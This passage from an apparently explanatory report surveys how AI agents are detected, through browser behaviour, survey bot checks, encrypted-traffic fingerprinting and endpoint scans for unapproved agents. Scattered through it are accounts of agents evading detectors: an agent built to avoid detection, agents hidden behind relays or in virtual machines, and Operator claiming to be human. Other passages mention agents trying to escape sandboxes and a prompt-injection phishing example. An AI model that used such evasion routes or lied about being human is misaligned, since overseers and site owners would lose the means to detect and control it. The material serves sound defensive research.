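Instructions can also change how an agent enters text. The forum task told agents to type their reply instead of pasting it, and only Claude for Chrome switched to keystrokes. On the other two tasks it entered text without pressing any keys, so a detector that looked only for superhuman typing speed would have missed it there.

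Mistakes were less useful for detection than one might expect, because Skyvern and Manus used the delete and backspace keys about as often as the students did, though for other reasons. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because it was trying out different suggestions from its model. Manus pressed delete before it started to fill in a field.

The agents' scrolling overlapped more with human behaviour than their typing or pointing did. The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures. Manus and Skyvern varied their scrolling distance at least as much as people did.

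### New tasks and short visits

A site owner can't train a classifier on everything visitors might do. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Behaviour alone did much worse because the tasks require different actions. A classifier trained without long forms has not learned how each agent fills them in. The classifier had to choose among eight answers, though, so the scores also fall when it confuses one agent with another. A site that only needs to tell agents from people may lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

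The combined scores need more caution. Each agent used the same few computers or cloud environments for all three tasks, and the students presumably kept using their own, so the browser features could help the classifier recognise a machine it had already seen. The test shows that the combined features work on a new task, but not how well they work when the computer is also unfamiliar, as it is for most visitors to a public website.

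The researchers also measured how the scores grew during a visit, from the first five seconds to three minutes. With both kinds of features, accuracy levelled off after about one minute. With behaviour alone, it took about three minutes, and most agents had finished their task by then. That is early enough for a shop to hold back an order, but usually too late to withhold an article. Prediction also can't start until the visitor does something, and an agent that only reads the page may never type or click.

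### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues then switched on two of Cloudflare's free tools, AI Crawl Control and Block AI Bots, and ran the seven agents through the same tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed every task.

Even the success with Manus probably had little to do with behaviour. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User while Claude for Chrome and Comet were running. Those requests came from the companies' own servers, and blocking them didn't stop the browsers on the researchers' computers. ChatGPT Agent also finished its tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests under the name ChatGPT-User.

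The paper compares this result with that of its own classifier, which detected all seven agents. But the classifier had been trained on these agents on this website, whereas Cloudflare's free tools mainly block known crawlers and have to work on any customer's site. The comparison is good evidence that a website owner who switches on such tools still admits most browsing agents, but we can learn little from it about what a commercial behavioural detector could achieve.

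Cloudflare has since launched Precursor, which has been available in its paid product for large companies from 13 July 2026. Precursor collects interaction signals across a whole session and adds the result to the visitor's bot score, according to *Cloudflare Precursor* (2026). The FP-Agent test did not include it.

### Different harnesses, different traces

An agent's habits can change with the product it runs in. When Kang and colleagues tested Claude through Anthropic's computer-use tool instead of the Chrome extension, Claude entered text character by character. Gemini and ChatGPT did too, with around 40 to 70 key presses per session. Skyvern typed up to 20 characters per field in the FP-Agent test but filled in Kang and colleagues' forms with almost no key presses.

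All three typing agents also had pointer paths longer than 150 pixels on the newsletter forms, and Kang and colleagues describe the pointer as moving from one click to the next. Path length does not show whether the pointer glided or jumped, since a 150-pixel jump adds the same distance as a slow 150-pixel movement.

Their classifier still separated the six agents and the human participants without a mistake when it had only behavioural data. That data included some differences in what the agents managed to do. For example, only two agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Such differences, like the final page that four of the agents skipped, may help identify agents only on a test site.

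Page events can reveal which model is choosing the actions, provided the harness stays the same. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js, on 1,050 tasks that involved looking up facts on Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, and a classifier tried to identify the model from these events. The study assumed the visitor was an agent, so it did not test whether the classifier could tell agents from people.

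For most models, the F1 score was above 0.70 on every set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The highest score was 0.96, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the Wikipedia sets, and the lowest was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. The most informative features were the time before the first action and the intervals between actions. Both depend partly on how long the model takes to respond, and making individual keystrokes look more human would not hide that delay.

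When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped almost to chance. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site owner would therefore need recordings of each model in each harness, and models and harnesses both change often.

Recognising that a model was absent from the training data was even harder. The team left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated it from the 13 others. The AUROC exceeded 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, on three of the four sets, even though it was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it.

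### Agents in online surveys

Survey companies have more reason than most websites to record behaviour, because they pay participants and an agent that answers in a person's place makes the data worthless. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends that researchers log keystrokes, mouse paths and switches between windows, because human motor patterns are harder for agents to reproduce than human text. It adds that some newer models already vary their mouse movements slightly.

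The most direct test of this advice comes from Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a survey taken by 125 people with high approval ratings and 25 times by each of five agents. Four of the agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google. Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. All five were told to behave like a person.

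| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score, with a threshold of 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Prolific's own bot check | 100% | 0% |

People made about 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between 6 and 10. Human pointers also changed direction more often and reached higher speeds. These numbers depend on the survey, so Gordon advises researchers to set new thresholds for each survey. If 1% of participants were agents, mouse tracking with these error rates would flag about four people for every agent.

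Prolific's own check had the best result, but outsiders can't examine it because the company has not published how it looks for "non-human or automated" behaviour. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes this objection from Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who showed in 2025 that an agent could pass the usual survey quality checks. He also pointed to Prolific's financial interest in the outcome.

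In a later preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the company used the check to estimate how common agents are. The check flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. According to Retraction Watch, Gordon attributes the flagged responses mainly to old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were poor, whereas AI agents did better than people on nearly every quality measure. The check had flagged none of the 124 people in the validation test, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2%. False alarms alone could therefore account for the flagged responses at the 12 companies, though not for those on Mechanical Turk.

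In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, an independent study, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones to browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. They made 270 attempts across three versions of the survey and three kinds of prompt. The Gemini agent refused every time. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck on the version that disabled pasting. Claude finished 18 of 30 attempts at that version, and the page registered mouse movements but no keyboard or paste events. The Perplexity and Claude results match what the FP-Agent team saw from Comet and Claude for Chrome.

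Agents were pasting text before these products came out. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's early agent Operator complete a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It passed every attention check and claimed to be human whenever asked, but it always pasted its written answers, even when the prompt told it to type. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how many people would also have been flagged for pasting.

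CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* describes a more demanding test. The survey company offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that gets past its detectors. The test puts 500 agents and 500 verified people in the same survey, with researchers at MIT as judges. CloudResearch says its mouse and timing analysis currently catches every commercial agent, but concedes that developers could remove the signs that now give agents away within months.

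### People who use AI themselves

Behavioural detection has a different problem when a person enters text that a chatbot wrote. Xu and Malkin also surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available. The researchers flagged participants who both copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who said they had used AI. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They could not independently confirm who had used a chatbot.

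Cruder signals did worse. Participants whom the researchers suspected of using AI switched tabs more often, but a rule based on tab switches had an F1 score of only 0.55. The suspected participants clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else and did not finish faster.

The evidence from exams is weaker and also concerns people with AI tools. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) studied 52 students who took an exam on computers in a supervised room. It counted how often each student selected text in a question, right-clicked or left the exam page, then grouped students with similar totals. These actions might mean that a student is consulting a browser extension or another window, but the study did not measure typing or pointer rhythm.

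A follow-up, *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026), used similar exam logs to label 23 of 52 students "high-risk". A model then predicted the label from the students' activity on the course website in the first eight weeks of term. It was right for 73% of them, compared with 56% if every student had been called low-risk. The labels are based on suspicious behaviour rather than confirmed cheating, so the study can't show how many of the 23 had used AI.

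Someone who reads an answer from a phone and types it in would leave none of these signs, and the keystrokes would have a human rhythm. Xu and Malkin note that their method would miss such a person too.

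## Can an observer of encrypted traffic tell that an agent is at work?

An internet provider, an employer's network team or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi can watch the encrypted traffic between a user's computer and an AI service. They can often recognise the service from its address. The size and timing of the packets may also reveal which agent or model is in use and what kind of task it is doing. In the main experiments, the researchers already knew the traffic was going to an AI model, so the results don't show whether an observer could pick out an agent by its traffic pattern alone.

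### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides what the packets contain, but not their size, direction, timing or destination. Packet sizes reveal more than one might expect. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, modern encryption makes a message longer by a small constant amount:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. If each token travels in its own message, the message containing "there" is three bytes longer than the one containing "is", even when both are encrypted. The gaps between messages also show how quickly the model is producing text.

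### A web search as seen from the network

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of agents running on the researchers' own machines. One of their examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, answering questions with a model from DeepSeek. When such an agent searches the web, reads a page and summarises it, an observer sees roughly this:

1. The harness sends the question to the model provider in a burst of outgoing packets. After a pause, the reply arrives, asking for a web search.
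2. Claude Code passes the search to the model provider, so there is more traffic to and from the provider but none to a search engine.
3. The model asks for a particular page. The computer looks up the website's address, opens a new connection and downloads the page.
4. The harness sends the text of the page to the model, which causes another outgoing burst.
5. The summary comes back as a stream of incoming packets.

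An agent's harness can send the next request as soon as a tool has finished, whereas in an ordinary chat the next request comes only after the person has read the reply and typed a new message.

The traffic pattern looks different if the agent runs in the cloud. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded a ChatGPT-based agent while it searched for papers on science.org and summarised them. The user's connection showed one burst of traffic during the search and another during the summary. OpenAI's servers ran the search, so an observer could infer it only from the pattern of bursts in the traffic to ChatGPT.

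### AgentPrint: recognising 50 agents

Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to test how much an observer can learn from this rhythm. They studied GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users customise with their own instructions, files and tools. The team chose 50 of the most popular, leaving out duplicates and any that used no tools, and prepared 150 prompts for each. A script entered the prompts in a browser while another program recorded the packets. This produced 7,311 recordings, and the team added 428 recordings of 166 other GPTs for an open-set test.

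AgentPrint processes a recording in three steps:

1. It divides the recording into 1,800 equal time slices. In a three-minute recording, each slice would last a tenth of a second.
2. For each slice, it counts the packets and adds up the bytes, separately for incoming and outgoing traffic. A slice with three incoming packets of 200, 200 and 150 bytes and one outgoing packet of 90 bytes becomes the numbers 3, 550, 1 and 90. The whole recording becomes 7,200 numbers.
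3. A neural network that looks for patterns across neighbouring slices assigns the recording to one of the GPTs.

The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the GPTs.

| Test | Only the connection to ChatGPT | All the browser's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, 50 GPTs | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Open-set, with other GPTs added | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The extra traffic helped mainly because some GPTs send users to particular outside websites. GPTs that mostly produced plain text were the hardest to tell apart.

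A second classifier identified the type of behaviour: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to a link, or answering in plain text. Its F1 score is 0.924 in the paper's main text but 0.889 in the appendix. Of the results here, this comes closest to separating an agent from a chatbot, because the plain-text answers involved no tools, but it compares GPTs only with other GPTs.

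The small drop in the open-set test is weak evidence that the method would work on real traffic, because only about 6% of the recordings came from GPTs outside the list of 50. A snapshot from October 2024 contained 755,297 GPTs, so a real observer would meet unlisted ones much more often, and each could produce a false match. The team also assumed that the observer knew when a conversation began and that the user was doing nothing else online. It chose prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions and discarded short plain-text answers, which are the least distinctive.

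### From agents to occupations

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether they could infer a person's job from the agents that person uses. They took 923 occupations from a US government database and sorted them into broad groups such as managers, medical workers and teachers. They used a language model to assess which work activities each agent could help with, which gave every agent a score for every group. To guess a user's group, they added up the scores of the user's agents, giving the most-used agents the most weight.

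Another language model created the simulated users by imagining a working day in each occupation and choosing five agents for it. The right group was among the method's top three guesses for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models can help with many tasks. Across all 923 occupations, the figure was 58.9%.

The real users were 49 people recruited through Prolific, who picked and ranked the agents they would probably use at work. The method's top three guesses included the person's occupational group 69.1% of the time. However, 33 of the 49 belonged to the three largest groups (managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers), so always guessing those three would have been right for 67%. The method's first guess was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager", which is better evidence that people's choice of agents reveals something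 about their occupation.

The researchers added random errors to the survey answers to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes, but they didn't record the respondents' traffic. The full process of inferring a real person's occupation from their encrypted traffic therefore remains untested.

### ANT: tasks, attacks and single actions

An employer's network team may care more about what an agent is doing than about which agent it is. Li and colleagues built the ANT dataset to measure how much the traffic reveals about an agent's activity. It contains 3,114 runs of 20 tasks by five combinations of harness and model. Each run is labelled by whether its task was malicious and by scenario: coding and data work, general questions, assessing scientific evidence, operating applications, or cyberattacks. The researchers also used the agents' logs to divide the runs into 40,049 shorter segments, and a language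 model labelled the action in each, such as a web search or writing code. These action labels fall into 47 groups.

The researchers tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods, eight of them on single actions. They hid the network addresses so that the methods had to rely on traffic patterns. The last column of the table shows what a method would score by giving the same answer every time.

| What the method had to recognise | Accuracy | Accuracy of one fixed answer |
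|---|---|---|
| Whether the task was malicious | 90.4–98.1% | 90.4% ("not malicious") |
| Which of five scenarios | 43.1–72.7% | about 33% ("general questions") |
| Which of 47 groups of actions | 35.5–46.2% | 25% ("search") |

The high accuracy in the first row hides large differences between the methods, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, found 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs. If one task in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every malicious task found.

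Detection depended heavily on the type of attack. Agents that broke into a practice website sent scans and malicious requests across the network, and several methods recognised nearly all of these runs. Four of those methods found none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The traffic from those tasks resembles ordinary coding because the malicious content is encrypted. Four other methods did relatively well on all three kinds of attack, but there were so few malicious runs that this is weak evidence they would do so elsewhere.

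Scenarios with similar steps were also hard to separate. Across all the methods, 35% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were mislabelled as general questions. Both tasks involve finding sources, reading them and writing an answer.

Most of the useful signal was in the traffic to the model. When the researchers retrained eight methods on that traffic alone, scenario accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. When they excluded it, accuracy fell by 4.3 points. An observer who sees only the link to the AI provider may therefore lose little accuracy.

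Recognising single actions would be harder in practice than in this test. The researchers marked where each action began using the agents' logs, which a network observer doesn't have. Even with that help, the methods succeeded mainly on common actions. The ten most frequent groups made up 72% of the test segments but at least 91% of each method's correct answers.

### Which model is replying

The traffic can also differ from one model to another. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten language models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (recall averaged across the models). In a test with one recording per prompt and model, using prompts absent from the training data, balanced accuracy was 95.7%.

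The best clues came from bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Their number, size, duration and spacing were enough for 94.2% accuracy. Bursts vary between models because models differ in how they divide text into tokens, how fast they generate them and how they phrase an answer. The software that serves the model may also affect bursts. The size of the smallest incoming burst hardly varied for a given model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this could come from technical records that the server adds, so they describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system rather than of the model alone.

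The ten models were small and openly available, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. A commercial service may run one model on many kinds of hardware and change its software without notice. Even modest changes made the classifier less accurate. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the team added instructions before and after each prompt, and to between 75% and 89% when they changed the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With 20 models instead of ten, accuracy was still 92.2%.

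The same study recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, all using the same small model. A classifier identified the type of task with about 86% balanced accuracy from the whole team's traffic. It reached 67% from a single agent's traffic when the agents communicated directly with one another, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other.

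### What the conversation is about

*Whisper Leak* tested whether an observer could find conversations about one chosen topic. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, then tested them on versions of the money-laundering question left out of training.

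The measure of performance was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if a detector can find every target without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

The paper also projects that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision for the same number of models, 17. This projection is fragile because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 unrelated conversations, which would cut the precision to 17% for an observer who found a fifth of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

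The researchers collected all the data before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each message to disguise its length. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, such padding only reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, although the researchers thought that was probably enough to make the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending several tokens together also helped, but some services that already did so remained vulnerable.

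### Why laboratory traffic can mislead

Scripts or automated test systems generated the traffic in all four studies. Research on website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the sites a person visits from encrypted traffic, gives an idea of how much this can inflate the results. Song, Mekala and colleagues, in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, a paper published in 2026, paid 30 people to browse 20 popular websites for more than 100 hours in total. They also sent a scripted browser to the same sites, then tested nine classifiers, seven of which are also in the ANT benchmark. The results for one of them, Var-CNN, are typical of the stronger methods:

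| Training traffic | Test traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Scripts | 98.9% |
| People | The same people | 75.6% |
| People | A person not in the training data | 46.8% |
| Scripts | People | Under 10% |

A classifier trained on scripted browsing did little better on people's traffic than guessing among the 20 sites, which would be right 5% of the time. Training it on more scripted data barely helped. The script went through much the same steps each time, while people stay on one page for many minutes, scroll, watch videos and follow their own interests.

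The drop may be a different size for agents, which are software and could be more consistent than people. But people write the prompts, and AgentPrint's training data came from prompts that the researchers chose for each GPT. ANT's training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks. Neither study shows how well its methods would work on the varied requests of actual users.

Song and colleagues also had an agent based on Claude browse ten of the sites. Classifiers trained on its traffic often did about three times as well on human traffic as those trained on the scripts' traffic. This suggests that an agent's web traffic resembles a person's more than a script's does. The researchers didn't try to tell the agent from the people, but the similarity could make that difficult for an observer who sees only the connections to websites.

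### What the observer can't see

All of these methods need a place on the path. An employer can watch its own network but not a laptop on a home connection. Even on the right network, the destination may be unclear. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, list several reasons:

- Many AI services sit behind content-delivery networks, which carry traffic for large numbers of unrelated sites from the same addresses.
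- Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models, so the traffic goes to the aggregator whichever model the agent uses.
- A relay can pass requests to an AI provider from a domain with an innocent name. Most agents can switch to one with a single setting.
- A model on the user's own computer sends no traffic to a provider at all.

A recognisable destination doesn't prove that an agent is at work, because a chatbot and an agent can use the same service. Network traffic also doesn't show which program opened a connection, so finding that out requires access to the computer itself.

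AgentPrint and *Whisper Leak* analyze traffic between a user and an AI service. This traffic can suggest that somebody is using a certain agent or asking about a certain topic, but it doesn't show what an agent does to anyone else. If a cloud agent tries to break into a shop's website, an observer near the user sees only traffic to the AI service, and one near the shop sees only requests from the agent's servers. ANT could connect the two because it recorded everything entering and leaving the machine running the agent.

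## Can an organisation find agents running on its own computers?

An administrator who can install software on a computer can learn which program opened a connection and what else that program did, which network traffic doesn't show. This is usually enough to find well-known products such as Claude Code. It works less well for a short script that an employee wrote, and it can fail completely if the user controls the machine and wants to hide the agent.

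### Unapproved agents at work

Security teams call AI tools that employees use without approval "shadow AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about shadow AI on 7 September 2026, citing Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. More than half said they did so every week, according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*.

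Those figures include chatbots. The figures for agents come mostly from companies that sell security products. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Canale and Soulis cite the security company Snyk, which examined nearly 10,000 developers' environments. Half the developers had at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some of these servers may have been approved.

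An unknown agent is a bigger risk than an unknown chatbot because it acts with its user's permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Agents can also create more unapproved software, such as scripts and scheduled jobs, some of which call a model themselves. Canale and Soulis model this growth. If a share φ of the existing items is agentic, each of those creates σ new items a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of all items a month, the total grows exponentially when

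σφ > δ

Suppose σφ is 0.10. If the organisation retires 5% of items a month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month. If it retires 15%, the total levels off. The level is ten items per employee if each employee's agents also add half an item a month. These numbers are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. Finding agents matters in this model because an organisation can't deliberately retire software it doesn't know about.

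### What an agent leaves on a computer

Process fingerprinting means recognising a program from the traces it leaves on the computer where it runs. For each running program, or process, the operating system records its file name, its location, the command that started it and the process that launched it (its parent). When a coding agent runs a test, for example, it usually starts a child process called a shell, which executes text commands.

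Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code with a home-made Python script on the same Windows workstation:

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | `claude.exe` in its usual location | Only `python.exe`, which runs any Python program |
| Child processes | Command shells | A command shell |
| Connections | Anthropic's address range | Anthropic's address range |
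| Installation | Editor extension, software package, launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Date of the last change to its project history | None |

Claude Code would be easy to find even if several of these traces were missing. The script left only two, the connection and the shell. An observer with administrator rights can also read Windows' record of recently run programs, but for the script this shows only that Python ran.

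Even the traces of a known product need checking. A publisher's digital signature on a program is good evidence only if it is valid. An early version of Canale and Soulis's detector read the publisher's name without verifying the signature, so it would have accepted a program that someone else had signed in a vendor's name. The detector also once reported leftovers of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a computer that had never had it, because another Copilot product had begun to use the same folder.

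Microsoft takes the product-based approach in Defender, its security software for company computers. A preview feature looks for agents on a list that includes Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, and records one entry for each combination of user, device and agent type. Somebody who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device therefore appears once. Microsoft says the feature supports more than 20 agents, but a private script will never be on such a list.

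### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis argue that an organisation can't find unlisted agents with only a rule that flags any Python or similar program with an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendant processes. The rule is based on how agents behave, since an agent stays connected to a remote service and runs commands.

They describe a program p by two sets of features:

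x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is its behaviour, such as the shape of its process tree and the number and timing of its connections. The other part, ι(p), is identity, meaning anything that names the software or the service it contacts. Generic names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because they don't identify a product. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

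If an agent a and a non-agent b behave identically, a detector f that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so f(a) = f(b). The detector must either flag both, which raises a false alarm on b, or flag neither, which misses a.

In one pair from their experiment, a Python script contacts the API through which programs use Anthropic's models every five seconds, and each time sends a harmless command to a shell. The second script is identical except that it contacts PyPI, a public index of Python packages. The rule above flags both. If a company had one agent like the first script and 19 scripts like the second, only 5% of the rule's alarms would be correct.

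The argument is true by definition, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins. Developers' computers run many such programs. For example, the common command `npm install` downloads software packages over an encrypted connection and may run their installation scripts in a shell.

Canale and Soulis also concede that the two programs would no longer be twins if a detector measured finer timing, because β would then differ between them. Unlike a package index, a model often streams its reply, and an agent may run its next command as soon as the reply ends. The traffic studies suggest that these patterns contain useful information, but this experiment didn't test them on the computer itself. The imitation agents used invalid access keys and received error messages instead of streamed replies, so the experiment couldn't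 have shown whether finer timing helps.

Identity alone can't separate an agent from a chatbot that uses the same service, so Canale and Soulis combine the two kinds of evidence.

### How Agent Detector works

Their open-source program, Agent Detector, is designed to scan a Windows computer every hour. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 entries for model endpoints, the names and addresses at which programs reach AI services. A scan has four main steps:

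1. It lists the running processes and their connections. Windows shows which process owns each connection and the address at the other end, but not the name of the service.
2. It tries to match each address to an AI service. For most services it relies on the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names that programs have looked up and the addresses they received. Anthropic reserves a range of addresses for its API, so the detector can recognise those without the cache.
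3. It checks whether a process connected to a model has a shell or similar program among its children or grandchildren. If so, it reports a probable agent.
4. It adds evidence from installed software, settings and usage history, and rates each finding as high, medium or low confidence.

If the program finds an unapproved tool with at least medium confidence, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge. It doesn't read prompts or block anything. It ignores web browsers' connections, so it can detect an agent inside Chrome only from other evidence, such as an installed extension.

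### The test against twins

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. The synthetic agents were scripts that imitated an agent's connections and processes without a model choosing their actions. Most contacted a real AI service, one used a stand-in for a model on the same computer, and one controlled a browser instead of a shell. The AI components were an MCP server, a program that called a model but had no tools, and a process that loaded a file named like software for running models.

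The nine ordinary workloads were three behavioural twins, five developer tasks such as downloading packages and building programs, and a script that had inherited a setting containing the address of an AI service. Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran each test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator.

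The table shows the results with ordinary permissions, counting a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged | AI components flagged | Ordinary workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Python or similar program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
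| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Outside the planned tests, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows file manager. Both rules missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser. The detector based on program names found none of the synthetic agents because none was a known product.

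Agent Detector's perfect F1 score of 1.00 overstates how well it works. It found two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and when run as an administrator, it missed one of those two every time. The researchers had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results on the same tests. One earlier version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next missed four agents whose providers share addresses with other websites. The detector's later results on those five cases show that the corrections worked, but not how well it would do on new programs.

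The standard for success was also generous, because a connection to a model could count as finding an agent. Agent Detector's rule for probable agents, which requires both a connection to a model and a shell, found 10 of the 12. The other two counted as found because they were connected to Anthropic's API, but the program without tools triggered the same kind of finding.

Nine workloads are too few to establish a false positive rate. Even if they were a random sample, which they weren't, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about a third. The comparison between the twins and the agents is better supported. It shows that the service's identity can distinguish programs that look the same under simple behavioural rules.

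The researchers also compared the detector's results with a separate inventory of the workstation that covered nine real tools. The two agreed on all nine, including three that had left only empty or leftover folders and one that was absent. But the inventory drew on many of the same sources, so the comparison mainly checks that the detector interpreted them correctly.

### What hourly scans miss

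The tests favoured Agent Detector because it scanned within seconds of each agent starting. To see what happens later, Canale and Soulis ran an intermittent agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed its connection after five. They scanned at 40 random moments and found the agent 15 times (37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%).

An hourly scan is more likely to detect an agent that people use for longer. If an agent like this one worked through eight scans, each with a 37.5% chance of detecting it, the chance of at least one detection would be about 98%, assuming the scans were independent. A script that ran for ten minutes a day would have only about a one-in-six chance of running during a scan, so the chance of detecting it that day would be about 6%.

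Agents that stay connected can be harder to find than agents that reconnect. For providers that share addresses with other websites, Agent Detector needs the service's name in the DNS cache. An agent that keeps one connection open doesn't look up the name again, so the entry expires while the agent is still working. In tests with four such providers, after five minutes the detector could no longer match any connection to its service. For OpenAI, this happened within one minute. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss these agents unless they leave other evidence.

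The detector also missed an agent that finished before the scan, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose processes are invisible to the main system. More frequent scans would help with the first but not the other two. One scan took about 0.15 seconds, so scanning time isn't the main obstacle.

### Continuous monitoring

Endpoint security tools run all the time on an organisation's computers, so they can record events as they happen. Microsoft's free tool Sysmon, for example, can log when a process starts, connects to the network or looks up a service's name. A rule could flag any process that looks up an AI service and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis expect this to catch short-lived agents and avoid the problem of expiring names, but they didn't test it. The rule would still need a list of AI services.

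Defender also continuously protects local agents. According to Microsoft, it looks for prompt injection, in which malicious text gives an agent new instructions, and can block dangerous actions before they happen. This protection covers agents that Defender already supports, so it doesn't find unlisted ones.

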